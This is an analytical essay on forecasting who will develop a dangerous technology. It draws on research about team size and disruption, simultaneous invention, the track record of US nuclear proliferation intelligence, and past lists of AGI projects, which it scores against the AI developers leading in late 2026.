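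Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) compared small and large teams in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They counted a work as more disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it replaced its predecessors, and as less disruptive if they cited both, which suggests that it extended them. Small teams were more disruptive by this measure. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), also reports that small teams drew on older and less popular ideas. If so, an agency that watched only big projects and fashionable topics would tend to miss the disruptive work.

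The measure has a serious flaw, though. It is

(F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and R the number that cite a reference but not the paper. Suppose F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12. The score is 4/20, or 0.2. Now suppose the authors had written the same paper with a longer list of references. More papers would cite something on the list, so R might rise to 32, and one of the six might move from F to B. The score would drop to 2/40, or 0.05, although the discovery is the same.

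Larger teams cite more references. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, tested how much this affects disruption scores, using about 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, then recalculated the scores. Small teams now scored lower than larger ones instead of higher. Huang and Xie also devised a measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. It ranked prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones far more reliably than the old measure did. On the new measure, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same field and decade.

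This is good evidence against the small-team advantage in science, but weaker evidence for a large-team advantage. On the new measure, a paper cited much more than the works it builds on scores high almost automatically. Celebrated papers attract many citations, and so do the papers of larger teams, so part of the result may reflect fame. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, and they did not study patents or software. They also report a 2025 finding by Petersen and colleagues that the small-team effect largely disappears after allowing for the numbers of references and citations, which may be the safest conclusion for now.

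A small team is different from a small organisation. John Walsh, who studies innovation, points out in The Conversation that the effect Wu and colleagues found already appears within the range of one to ten people. Ten people could be a whole start-up or a small part of a large company, and Maiman built the first laser with little money inside an aircraft company. Findings about teams are therefore little help in deciding whether to list incumbents or entrants.

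### Simultaneous discovery

Breakthroughs often have several independent discoverers, though all these studies treat each as having one. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that discoveries with only one discoverer are rare, because discoveries come when conditions are right for them. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, reviews this literature and adds the histories of about a dozen famous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. The US Supreme Court found that Morse and three Europeans had invented the telegraph so close together in time that none could have copied another.

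Lemley gives several reasons why this happens. Many people notice the same demand, or a component gets cheaper and makes an old idea practical for everybody. Inventors also work from the same stock of knowledge and take the next step when the previous one is complete.

Critics have attacked both the statistics and the histories. A list of 148 simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are without the total number of discoveries. They would be 74% of a total of 200, but only 7% of 2,000. Lemley cites a more sceptical reading of the record by Brannigan and Wanner (1983). Howells and Katznelson argue in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) that he has his facts wrong about Edison, the Wrights, Watt, Fleming and the early automobile. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complained that the critique was full of personal attacks, and he stood by his thesis.

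Part of the dispute is about what counts as the same invention at the same time. Lemley cites the sewing machine, which Walter Hunt invented about ten years before Elias Howe. Ten years may be close enough for an argument about patents, but it is a long time if the invention is a weapon. Lemley also notes that Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better aircraft than the Wrights. This shows how quickly rivals can overtake a pioneer, but not that they would have flown without the Wrights.

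When several groups are in close competition, stopping one of them achieves little. Suppose five groups are working on a weapon, and each will finish at a random time in the next ten years, independently of the others. On average, the first will finish after 20 months and the second after 40. A government that shuts down one group at random delays the weapon by only 4 months on average, because four times out of five it picks a group that would not have been first. If the government knew which group would finish first and stopped it, it would delay the weapon by 20 months on average, until the second group finished.

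Now suppose that all five are waiting for the same component to become cheap, and that each will finish at a random moment in the two years after it does. Even stopping the eventual winner then delays the invention by only 4 months on average. An observer who can see the price falling may be able to predict the date to within a couple of years, but each group still has only a one in five chance of being first, so the date is easier to predict than the inventor. The date isn't always predictable, though. The *New York Times* got the date of the first flight wildly wrong in 1903, even though several people were already trying to fly.

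### When incumbents are a good guess

Chandy and Tellis's results seem to contradict Tushman and Anderson's. Every radical innovation in Chandy and Tellis's sample used a substantially different core technology, which should have made old skills obsolete, yet incumbents introduced about three quarters of those launched after the Second World War. The results fit together better if one considers everything a new product requires. Skill with gears helps little in making quartz watches, but money, factories and customers still help. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two upheavals in the search for cancer drugs, adds that the outcome also depends on whether a firm can get the new skills. An incumbent that can hire the right people, or form an alliance with the newcomer that employs them, may lose less than its outdated skills suggest.

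So incumbents are a good guess for who will make a breakthrough when progress builds on skills and capital they already have, a reasonable guess when they can quickly acquire what they lack, and a poor guess when progress makes their advantages worthless and they are slow to respond.

The postwar pattern would apply to AI only if the decisive advance required something the leading developers already had, such as the capital for very large training runs, or could soon copy. The prewar pattern would apply only if a new method made most of those assets unnecessary and the leaders were slow to adopt it. A lone inventor would be a serious candidate only if the crucial idea could not be divided into parts and one person could test it cheaply. Simultaneous discovery would be likely if rival developers worked from the same published research and similar hardware. It would be less likely if the important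 results stayed secret, since few people can invent anything when knowledge is scarce and closely guarded, as Lemley notes, citing the historian Joel Mokyr.

It is also unclear who the incumbents in AI are, and an analyst would have to settle this before using any of these percentages. Where no earlier product had met a need, Chandy and Tellis counted the service people had used before, so the previous generation of the telephone answering machine was a human answering service. For an AI system that does most people's jobs, the same rule might make employment agencies the incumbents, though they are unlikely to build such a system. Companies that sell today's AI models are much more plausible developers, but counting them as the incumbents may include companies that were entrants a few years ago.

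## The record of nuclear proliferation forecasts

Nuclear weapons provide the best-measured test of whether anyone can identify the developers of a dangerous technology in advance. From 1957, American intelligence agencies frequently recorded which states they expected to seek the bomb, and the government has since declassified many of these forecasts. Historians also know the outcomes, apart from a few disputed cases. Researchers can therefore count the false alarms as well as the successes, which they cannot do with the Wrights or Aum Shinrikyo.

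### The 1940s: the right country and the wrong date

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States feared that Germany would be the first to build a bomb. Germany was the obvious candidate because it had the scientists and the motive. But its army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the project stayed small. Allied investigators learned this from captured papers in late 1944. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) describes the fear of a Nazi bomb as real but short-lived.

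In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, inferred from a lack of published research that the Americans were secretly working on an atomic bomb. He had gone to a university library to see whether anyone had responded to a paper on uranium that he had published in 1940. He found no responses, and he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and that the physicists who used to write them had stopped publishing. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. American physicists had in fact agreed to withhold their papers to hide what they knew. The missing papers were weaker evidence than they now look, because many physicists had stopped publishing when they moved to radar work. Stalin's government also did not depend on Flyorov's inference, since Soviet spies had been reporting on the British project since 1941.

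After the Second World War, American officials were certain that the Soviet Union would be the next country to build a nuclear bomb, and they set up intelligence systems to track its progress. In July 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable date was mid-1953. Analysts repeated those dates in July 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August, nearly four years before the date they had judged most probable.

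### Eight candidates in 1963

In June 1963 the American intelligence agencies completed a joint National Intelligence Estimate on which other countries might get nuclear weapons in the next ten years. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had them. The estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (CIA, 1963), names eight more countries with the physical and financial resources to develop nuclear weapons and a means of delivering them: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany.

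Six states have built nuclear weapons since then. China tested one in October 1964. Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967, according to the historian Avner Cohen. India exploded its first device in 1974, South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Pakistan and North Korea held their first tests in 1998 and 2006. The six exclude Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet weapons in 1991. Three of the six were on the list, so its recall was 50%. The other five countries listed never built the bomb, so its precision was 3/8, or 38%.

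Judging the estimate over sixty years is harsh on the analysts, who were asked about only ten. China and Israel were the only countries to acquire weapons in those ten years, which ended in June 1973, and both were among the eight countries listed. Over that period, the estimate had 100% recall and 25% precision (2/8). India exploded a nuclear device eleven months after the period ended.

The analysts expected only two of the eight countries to pursue the bomb. They believed that only China had started a weapons programme, and that Israel would probably try to produce a weapon in the next several years unless outside pressure deterred it. They thought the other six were able but unlikely to do so. If only China and Israel are counted as predictions, the forecast had 100% recall and 100% precision over the ten years.

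President Kennedy had sounded much more alarmed in March 1963, when he warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the warning to a secret memorandum in which the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973 and warned that many more could follow as the cost fell. McNamara's list had Australia and South Africa where the CIA's June estimate had Canada and Italy, which makes his the better of the two in the long run. Lavoy presumed the two lists were the same, but he was working from a copy of the June estimate from which censors had removed the names.

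| List from 1963 | Recall to mid-1973 | Precision to mid-1973 | Recall to date | Precision to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA: eight states able to build the bomb | 2/2 (100%) | 2/8 (25%) | 3/6 (50%) | 3/8 (38%) |
| CIA: two states expected to try | 2/2 (100%) | 2/2 (100%) | 2/6 (33%) | 2/2 (100%) |
| McNamara: eight states that might acquire it | 2/2 (100%) | 2/8 (25%) | 4/6 (67%) | 4/8 (50%) |

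Kennedy's number was far too high. At the end of the 1970s there were six to eight nuclear states, depending on how one counts India and South Africa. But Kennedy had described a possibility, and he was trying to prevent it. The treaty restricting nuclear tests followed in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, in 1968. Lavoy credits American policy with slowing the spread considerably. If he is right, the warning was wrong partly because people heeded it. However, in June 1963, before either treaty existed, the CIA's analysts predicted no widespread proliferation in the next ten years. They had noticed that most countries able to build nuclear weapons were already choosing not to.

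The analysts' estimates of how long each country would need show that ability had little to do with the outcome. They judged that Canada could test a nuclear device one to two years after deciding to, Israel and Sweden two to three, India and West Germany four to five, and Italy and Japan five to six. Canada, the closest, never tried to build a bomb. The analysts had warned that political determination and strategic aims would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill.

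The forecasters also did well on the date of China's first nuclear test, though partly by luck. They thought the test could come in early 1964 but was more likely late that year or afterwards, and it took place on 16 October 1964. They based this estimate on the plutonium that a newly photographed reactor might produce, but the device used enriched uranium, which they did not know China could make.

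The three states missing from the CIA's list all looked too poor or too uninterested at the time. The analysts wrote that sub-Saharan Africa had no aspiring nuclear powers, and they mentioned South Africa by name only as a supplier of nuclear materials. As a special case, they described a country that lacked the skills to build a bomb but might get one by drawing on the people and industry of others. Their example was Egypt, which never built one. Pakistan later roughly fit this description, building its bomb with the help of centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

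The forecasters corrected part of the list fairly quickly. Lavoy reports that by January 1966 they had a new estimate, which listed Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the countries most likely to want nuclear weapons in the following decade. They judged that all three would need substantial outside help, but South Africa needed less than they expected.

### How American analysts improved

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, collected the American estimates from 1957 to 1966 and scored their assessments of each country's intentions. An assessment counted as correct if the analysts put the chance that a country would pursue the bomb above 50% and it did so in the stated period, or if they put the chance below 50% and it did not. Of the 199 assessments clear enough to test, close to 80% were correct. Another 54 were too vague to test because the analysts wrote only that a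 country "might" or "could" do something.

The analysts' accuracy rose sharply between 1957 and 1960. According to Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, they were right 39% of the time in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960, and they stayed above 80% in 1961 and 1963. In 1957 they thought it almost certain that a growing number of countries would obtain nuclear weapons within a decade, and gave Japan an even chance. Simply predicting that no country would pursue the bomb would have been right 58% of the time in 1957 and 1958, compared with 49% for the analysts. From 1960 to 1966, the same rule would have been right 64% of the time, compared with 87% for the analysts.

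Miller's counts also show that the analysts came to raise fewer false alarms but still missed about a quarter of the cases of pursuit. In 1957 and 1958, they predicted pursuit 32 times and were right 14 times, a precision of 44%. They predicted restraint 11 times and were wrong 4 times, so they caught 14 of the 18 cases of pursuit, a recall of 78%. From 1960 to 1966, they were right in 43 of 51 predictions of pursuit and wrong in 13 of 105 predictions of restraint. Precision nearly doubled to 84%, while recall was almost unchanged at 77% (43 of 56).

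Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures, and he supports this largely by ruling out other causes. Kennedy gave proliferation a higher priority, but he took office in 1961, after accuracy had risen, and the test ban came later still. Satellites began to photograph foreign nuclear sites around the time accuracy improved, but they concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, whereas much of the improvement was in judgments about American allies in Europe and Japan. The assessments of Israel got worse. The number of members from 1957 on the senior board that approved the estimates was the same in 1960 as in 1958. The analysts also did not start using vaguer language, which would have made their forecasts harder to prove wrong.

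There is also some more direct evidence of learning. In October 1958 the agencies held a post-mortem on that year's estimate, and the State Department then asked its embassies for more reporting on the politics of the bomb. Miller finds that accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for countries the agencies had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, but by only about 14 for the others, after allowing for differences between countries. This is consistent with learning, but almost equally consistent with the agencies simply having better information.

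The 199 assessments are also less independent than their number suggests, because they come from only seven estimates. Once the analysts had decided that Italy did not want a bomb, they could repeat that judgment in later estimates and be counted correct each time. A better check is an estimate from 1974, which Miller scored separately and found 89% correct.

North Korea is not among the 35 countries and groups of countries in Miller's data. This is consistent with his rules, since its weapons programme probably started after the last ten-year period had ended. But accuracy figures of this kind cover only the countries that analysts assessed, so they do not show whether analysts were looking at the right ones.

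### Inspections, imports and size

Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist, used archival records to compare several intelligence services' estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time.

Large programmes were harder to assess. Analysts collected more information about them, but not enough to make up for their complexity. Analysts were also more likely to misjudge programmes that produced electricity as well. Programmes that relied on imports were harder to assess too, which surprised Bollfrass, because foreign supply chains should give outsiders more chances to detect a programme. British and American intelligence watched A. Q. Khan buy equipment abroad for years and still underestimated Pakistan's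 progress.

International inspections made forecasts more accurate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons, and stricter inspection rules tended to coincide with better intelligence estimates. Inspectors mostly check the accounts of plants that governments have declared. A government that wants a bomb must either falsify those accounts or build secret plants, and both are harder to hide than a change of use at an openly operated plant. Some of the effect may come from selection, because a country with nothing to hide is both more willing to accept strict rules and easier to judge.

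Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* examines in detail what American, British and West German intelligence wrote about the nuclear programmes of India and Argentina. The analysts used inspectors' findings, but they learned at least as much from which agreements each government refused to sign. They kept watching India because it had rejected the NPT, even though it insisted its programme was peaceful.

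Agreements could also mislead forecasters. India's explosion in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied on the condition that India use it peacefully. American, British and German analysts had assumed that India would keep its promises to its suppliers, although India had said openly that a "peaceful" nuclear explosion would not break them. British analysts did mention in a paper that India might evade the rules at the Canadian reactors, but they deleted the remark before sharing the paper with allies.

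In August 1972, American intelligence agencies put the odds at roughly even that India would test a nuclear device in the next several years and call it peaceful. They then paid less attention to India and gave no warning of its test in May 1974. Their own post-mortem found that they had not given India enough priority, and that each group collecting intelligence had assumed another was responsible for finding the hard evidence. British analysts had forecast in early 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. The test came five years and four months after that forecast, which was therefore technically correct but did not help anyone who relied on it.

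In Argentina, by contrast, analysts missed a suspicious plant but seem to have judged the government's intentions correctly. In 1978 the government secretly began to build a plant for enriching uranium, a process that can make fuel for reactors or, taken further, material for bombs. Only about a dozen people knew of the whole project. The plant does not appear in any of the three services' assessments that Bollfrass found from before Argentina announced it in November 1983, though the CIA later claimed to have known since 1981. A former Argentine official recalled that the American embassy's nuclear attaché had asked to visit the site because of satellite pictures, but that his hosts camouflaged everything and he learned nothing. Yet American analysts judged after the Falklands War that Argentina had little reason to want nuclear weapons, and Bollfrass thinks they were right.

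For both countries, the analysts usually described existing facilities accurately but had much more trouble judging what the government meant to do with them. More information about intentions did not reliably help. One reason, Bollfrass suggests, is that a country's leaders may not have decided yet.

### Statistical models and long-range forecasts

Analysts may struggle to judge intentions, but a statistical model can instead use circumstances, such as whether a country has a nuclear-armed rival or a powerful ally. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 variables that earlier researchers considered important. One of his methods was cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest. Few of the variables explained past proliferation well, and even fewer improved predictions.

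Few countries have ever started a weapons programme, so with 31 variables, some combination will fit the past by chance. Even a very good model would raise many false alarms. Suppose that a country starts a programme in 5 out of every 1,000 country-years (one country for one year), and that a model detects 90% of the starts and wrongly flags only 5% of the other years. For every 1,000 country-years, it would flag an average of 4.5 real starts and about 50 false ones, so about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

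In *Predicting Proliferation*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) looked for "triggers", the conditions under which a country with the necessary technology is most likely to begin a full weapons programme. Triggers are more useful than a long list of risk factors, because many countries keep the option of building a bomb open for decades without using it. The study also judged theories by how well they predicted cases not used to fit the model. However, in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, Kaplow (2024) trained models on one period at a time, tested them on others, and concluded that the causes of proliferation have shifted since 1945. A model fitted to the Cold War may therefore be misleading today.

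Human experts have done better than these results might suggest. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked them how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Some of the forecasters specialised in nuclear matters, and the rest were well-educated generalists. By 2022, when the last forecasts could be scored, India, Pakistan and North Korea had declared themselves nuclear powers and carried out verified tests.

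The specialists put the outcome on the right side of 50% in 96% of their forecasts and the generalists in 94%. Since most candidates never tested a weapon, these figures are less impressive than they sound. Answering "no" every time would have scored about 92% on the specialists' questions and 94% on the generalists'. The specialists' advantage is much clearer in recall and precision, which one can work out from the published counts. They gave a chance above 50% in 66 forecasts and were right in 51 of them, a precision of 77%, and these 51 were 74% of the cases in which a test did occur. The generalists had a precision of 55% and a recall of only 41%. (These figures leave out forecasts of exactly 50%.)

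So specialists had some ability to forecast proliferation up to 25 years ahead, even though they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also tested forecasts of changes to national borders, and there specialists did no better than generalists. The sample was small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988. The task was also easier than finding an unknown developer, because the researchers gave the specialists a list of candidates and asked which would test openly. The candidates were already known suspects, and India had exploded a device 14 years before the first round of forecasts.

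### Too many suspects and too little progress

These studies seem to disagree about the direction of the errors. Miller found that analysts in the late 1950s suspected far too many countries. According to Bollfrass, a 2014 study by Montgomery and Mount of American failures to predict nuclear weapons programmes found a tendency to overestimate, with some underestimates. But Bollfrass's own comparison found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

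Most of the disagreement probably arises because the researchers scored different things. Miller scored predictions of whether a country would seek the bomb at all. Kennedy's warning was about the number of nuclear states, and Bollfrass's ratio concerns how far countries had progressed. An agency can easily overestimate how many countries will seek or acquire the bomb while underestimating how far they have progressed. An analyst in 1949 could have believed both that a dozen countries would soon want a bomb and that the Soviet Union was four years away from one.

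The choice of countries also affects which errors a study finds. Any mistake about the intent of a country that never seeks nuclear weapons must be an overestimate, and any mistake about whether a country that builds them will do so must be an underestimate. A study that includes many countries like Belgium and Italy will therefore tend to find false alarms, while one that concentrates on real programmes will tend to find missed progress, even if the same analysts wrote all the estimates. The studies also cover different periods. Bollfrass's ratio begins in the 1960s, when American analysts had already stopped suspecting most of Western Europe.

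This explanation does not account for every error. In 2003, American intelligence credited Iraq with weapons programmes it no longer had, a case that Bollfrass treats as a major exception. His study of India and Argentina found that analysts were more likely to overestimate a country when they believed one of its rivals was building the bomb, as they did with India after China's first test. They also overcorrected after failing to foresee India's 1974 nuclear explosion, expecting India to produce an arsenal much sooner than it did.

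### From states to companies

The nuclear record supports a fairly optimistic view of using short lists to forecast about ten years ahead. Analysts who knew which countries had the reactors, money and engineers could name every country that would get the bomb in the next decade, though they also named some that would not. AI developers also need equipment and skilled people that outsiders can partly observe, so a list based on capability might work similarly well as long as those requirements stay hard to meet.

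Forecasting is easier with AI companies in one respect. Intent was the hardest thing to judge about a state, because every government with a reactor could say that it wanted electricity. The leading AI companies say openly that they are trying to build systems more capable than any that exist, and they compete for investors and staff by doing so. For them, at least, an observer does not have to guess whether they want the technology. (A secret project, whether a state's or a company's, would bring the old problem back.)

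Forecasting which companies might matter in AI is much harder in another respect, because nobody has a complete list of them. Nuclear analysts can start from a list of fewer than 200 states, which rarely appear or merge, yet American analysts did not treat Pakistan and South Africa as serious candidates until 1966. People can found an AI company, buy one or move its staff elsewhere within months, so a ten-year forecast has to allow for organisations that do not exist yet.

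Bollfrass found that reliance on imports and large size made nuclear programmes harder to judge. AI developers buy chips from a few suppliers and run enormous projects, but these findings suggest that this may not make them easy to follow. The finding on inspections is more encouraging, although trained models are harder to track than plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare it with the records, while a developer can copy a model without changing the original. Inspections would have to rely on something harder to copy, such as the chips.

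The largest gap in this record is that the scores above measure only how well forecasters predicted who would get the bomb. None of these studies tested whether anyone could predict which nuclear state would have an accident, lose a weapon to thieves or use one in a war. The 1963 estimate judged that accidents would become more likely as more countries acquired weapons, especially because safety measures are expensive and tempting to skip, but it gave no view on which of the eight countries would skip them. Much of what a government would want to know about AI developers is which ones would be careless, since a company could cause a catastrophe that way while trying to make a useful product.

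## Past lists and forecasts of AI developers, checked against who led

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American research group, compiled lists of AI developers in 2017 and 2020, and a forum post from December 2022 ranked the companies most likely to build AGI. All three lists are old enough to check against the companies that lead in late 2026.

### Two surveys of AGI projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find every active AGI project in the world and found 45. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the search and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

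Both surveys relied on public sources, such as earlier reviews, the AGI field's journal and conferences, and web searches. For the second, the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had published or updated anything in the previous three years. They recorded its country, size, stated goals and type of institution, and whether it had military connections.

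The second survey is also a test of the first. Its wider search found 70 projects that had been active in 2017, so the first survey had found at most 45 of the 70, or 64%. The true share may be lower, because the second search probably missed some projects too. Six of the projects the first survey missed had no website in 2017, and no search of public sources could have found them then.

Most of the projects that the first survey missed were small, and none had more than about 30 staff. This is reassuring only if a small project could not be dangerous.

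The first list also went out of date quickly. Of the 72 projects active in 2020, it included only 33, or 46%. It missed another 24 that already existed in 2017, and the other 15 started later. Even a complete list in 2017 would have covered only 79% of the 72.

Any project can claim to be building AGI, so the claim is weak evidence that it is. Fitzgerald and colleagues set aside 39 further projects that used the term but showed little sign of working on AGI, including a program for playing checkers.

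They classed four of the 72 projects as large, meaning roughly 50 or more full-time staff: OpenAI, DeepMind (a London company that Google had bought in 2014), Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic projects in Lausanne that simulated brains on computers, and both have since ended without producing anything like AGI. So even a short list of the biggest projects was half wrong, though it did include OpenAI, which soon took the lead.

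The researchers used staff numbers because developers often did not publish their budgets or computing power. They also described AGI as something people could build anywhere with enough talent and "modest computing resources". Counting staff was a sensible way to judge a project on that assumption, but it looks much less sensible now that companies spend billions of dollars on chips.

They made a similar judgment about methods, leaving out deep learning projects that did not say they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks and underlies all of today's leading models, was already so popular that including all such projects would have swamped the survey. They knew that researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. They collected most of their data between June and September 2020, just after OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model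 that persuaded many people that deep learning could get there.

This rule put Google Brain, one of the most important deep learning laboratories, in an appendix of other notable projects because it was not focused enough on AGI. Google was still on the main list because it owned DeepMind. Alibaba appeared only in the appendix, as one of seven large technology companies that the researchers searched carefully without finding any sign of AGI work.

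### A ranking from December 2022

On 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, simeon_c gave an 85% chance that any AGI built before 2030 would come from an organisation already trying to build it. simeon_c argued that training very large models takes software and practical tricks that a company accumulates over years, so a newcomer could hardly catch up in a couple of years. By this reasoning, there were fewer than 15 candidates, all companies in the United States or Britain.

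The post also ranked OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely to build AGI first, followed by the big technology companies known as FAANG (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google). It ranked recently created companies last and named Adept, Inflection, Keen Technologies, Cohere and Character. According to a footnote, senior researchers from the leading laboratories had started some of these companies, so they did not lack expertise. But most would probably lack the money and computing power of OpenAI and DeepMind.

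Nobody can score the 85% forecast until someone builds AGI or 2030 arrives. So far it looks good, because every company that has led since December 2022 was already at work then. Low expectations for the five newcomers also look justified. In 2024 the founders of Inflection, Adept and Character left for Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively, taking many of their staff with them.

The argument has held up less well than the forecast. DeepSeek and xAI, neither of which existed when simeon_c wrote, came close to the leaders within two years of being founded. Both started with some expertise, since xAI hired experienced researchers and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already trained models. But most new companies do, so a forecaster who assumes newcomers know nothing will underestimate them.

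The post's most important omission was Anthropic, which was then about two years old and had raised roughly $700 million. A little over a year later, it had the strongest model in the world. The post's list of new companies ended with "etc.", so the author may have had Anthropic in mind, but that would have put it in the least likely group.

### The leading developers of late 2026

Checking the lists requires a measure of who leads. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

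The table below covers eleven leading developers. Lead time runs from September 2020, when GCRI's researchers finished most of their data collection, to each developer's first model near the frontier.

| Developer | Founded | 2020 survey | Ranking of December 2022 | Near the frontier by | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Listed, among the four largest | Most likely | GPT-4, March 2023 | 2½ years |
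| Google | 1998 (DeepMind 2010) | DeepMind listed, among the four largest; Google Brain in the appendix | Most likely, through DeepMind | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 3¼ years |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Did not exist | Not named | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | None |
| Mistral | 2023 | Did not exist | Did not exist | Mistral Large, February 2024 | None |
| Meta | 2004 | Listed, through its CommAI project | Possible | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Nearly 4 years |
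| DeepSeek | 2023 | Did not exist | Did not exist | R1, January 2025 | None |
| xAI | 2023 | Did not exist | Did not exist | Grok 3, February 2025 | None |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Appendix only | Not named | Qwen3, July 2025 | None |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Did not exist | Did not exist | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | None |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Not listed | Not named | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | None |
| Xiaomi | 2010 | Not listed | Not named | MiMo models, 2026 | None |

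"Near the frontier" takes some judgment. For Alibaba, Moonshot, xAI and Z.ai, it means matching a score on Epoch AI's index that the leading model had first reached less than seven months earlier. (The xAI score is for a smaller version of Grok 3.) For the other companies, the date is that of the first model whose published test results came close to the leader's, so it is less certain. In several cases, an earlier model might also qualify.

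Of these companies, only OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on the main 2020 list, and only those three appear in the 2022 ranking. Five of the others did not exist when GCRI searched. The remaining three, all Chinese, already existed. The researchers considered and rejected Alibaba, while Xiaomi and Z.ai appear nowhere in the survey. They may have missed Z.ai, then a year-old company with roots at Tsinghua University, because they searched mainly in English. Xiaomi was known for making phones, so they had no obvious reason to include it in a survey of AGI projects.

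The lists do much better at identifying the companies that have held the lead. In Epoch AI's data, every model that set a record between March 2023 and September 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The next table scores each list against all eleven leading developers and then against these three, counting DeepMind as Google.

| List | Recall, eleven developers | Precision, eleven developers | Recall, three record-holders | Precision, three record-holders |
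|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey, all 72 projects | 3/11 (27%) | 3/72 (4%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/72 (3%) |
| 2020 survey, four largest | 2/11 (18%) | 2/4 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/4 (50%) |
| 2022 ranking, all 11 companies named | 3/11 (27%) | 3/11 (27%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/11 (18%) |
| 2022 ranking, top two | 2/11 (18%) | 2/2 (100%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/2 (100%) |

Making the lists longer barely helped. The 68 smaller projects in the 2020 survey and the nine lower-ranked companies in the 2022 post each added one leading developer, Meta, and no record-holder. Someone who had watched only OpenAI and DeepMind since 2020 would have identified two of the three record-holders with no false alarms, but would have missed nine of the eleven developers near the frontier.

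Three is a very small sample. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, the short list might have had perfect recall, and if one more team had left and done equally well, recall would have been only 50%.

### The top three and the companies behind them

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead then changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, and models typically kept it for about seven weeks.

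Those figures are for models, however, and a new leading model often comes from the same company as the one it replaces. Of the five models that set records in Epoch AI's list from September 2024 to June 2025, four belonged to OpenAI and one to Google, which led for 16 days. So a government tracking which company had the strongest model would have needed to update its answer much less often than the turnover of models suggests.

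The gap between the top three developers and the rest is also smaller than an unbroken run of records implies. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.1, the same as OpenAI's o3, which had held the record that spring. Grok 4 missed the record because OpenAI had released the stronger o3-pro the month before. In Epoch AI's table of models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scores 155.1, and Meta's Muse Spark, from April, scores 154.6. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so it is unclear which model is better. Both scored well below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0.

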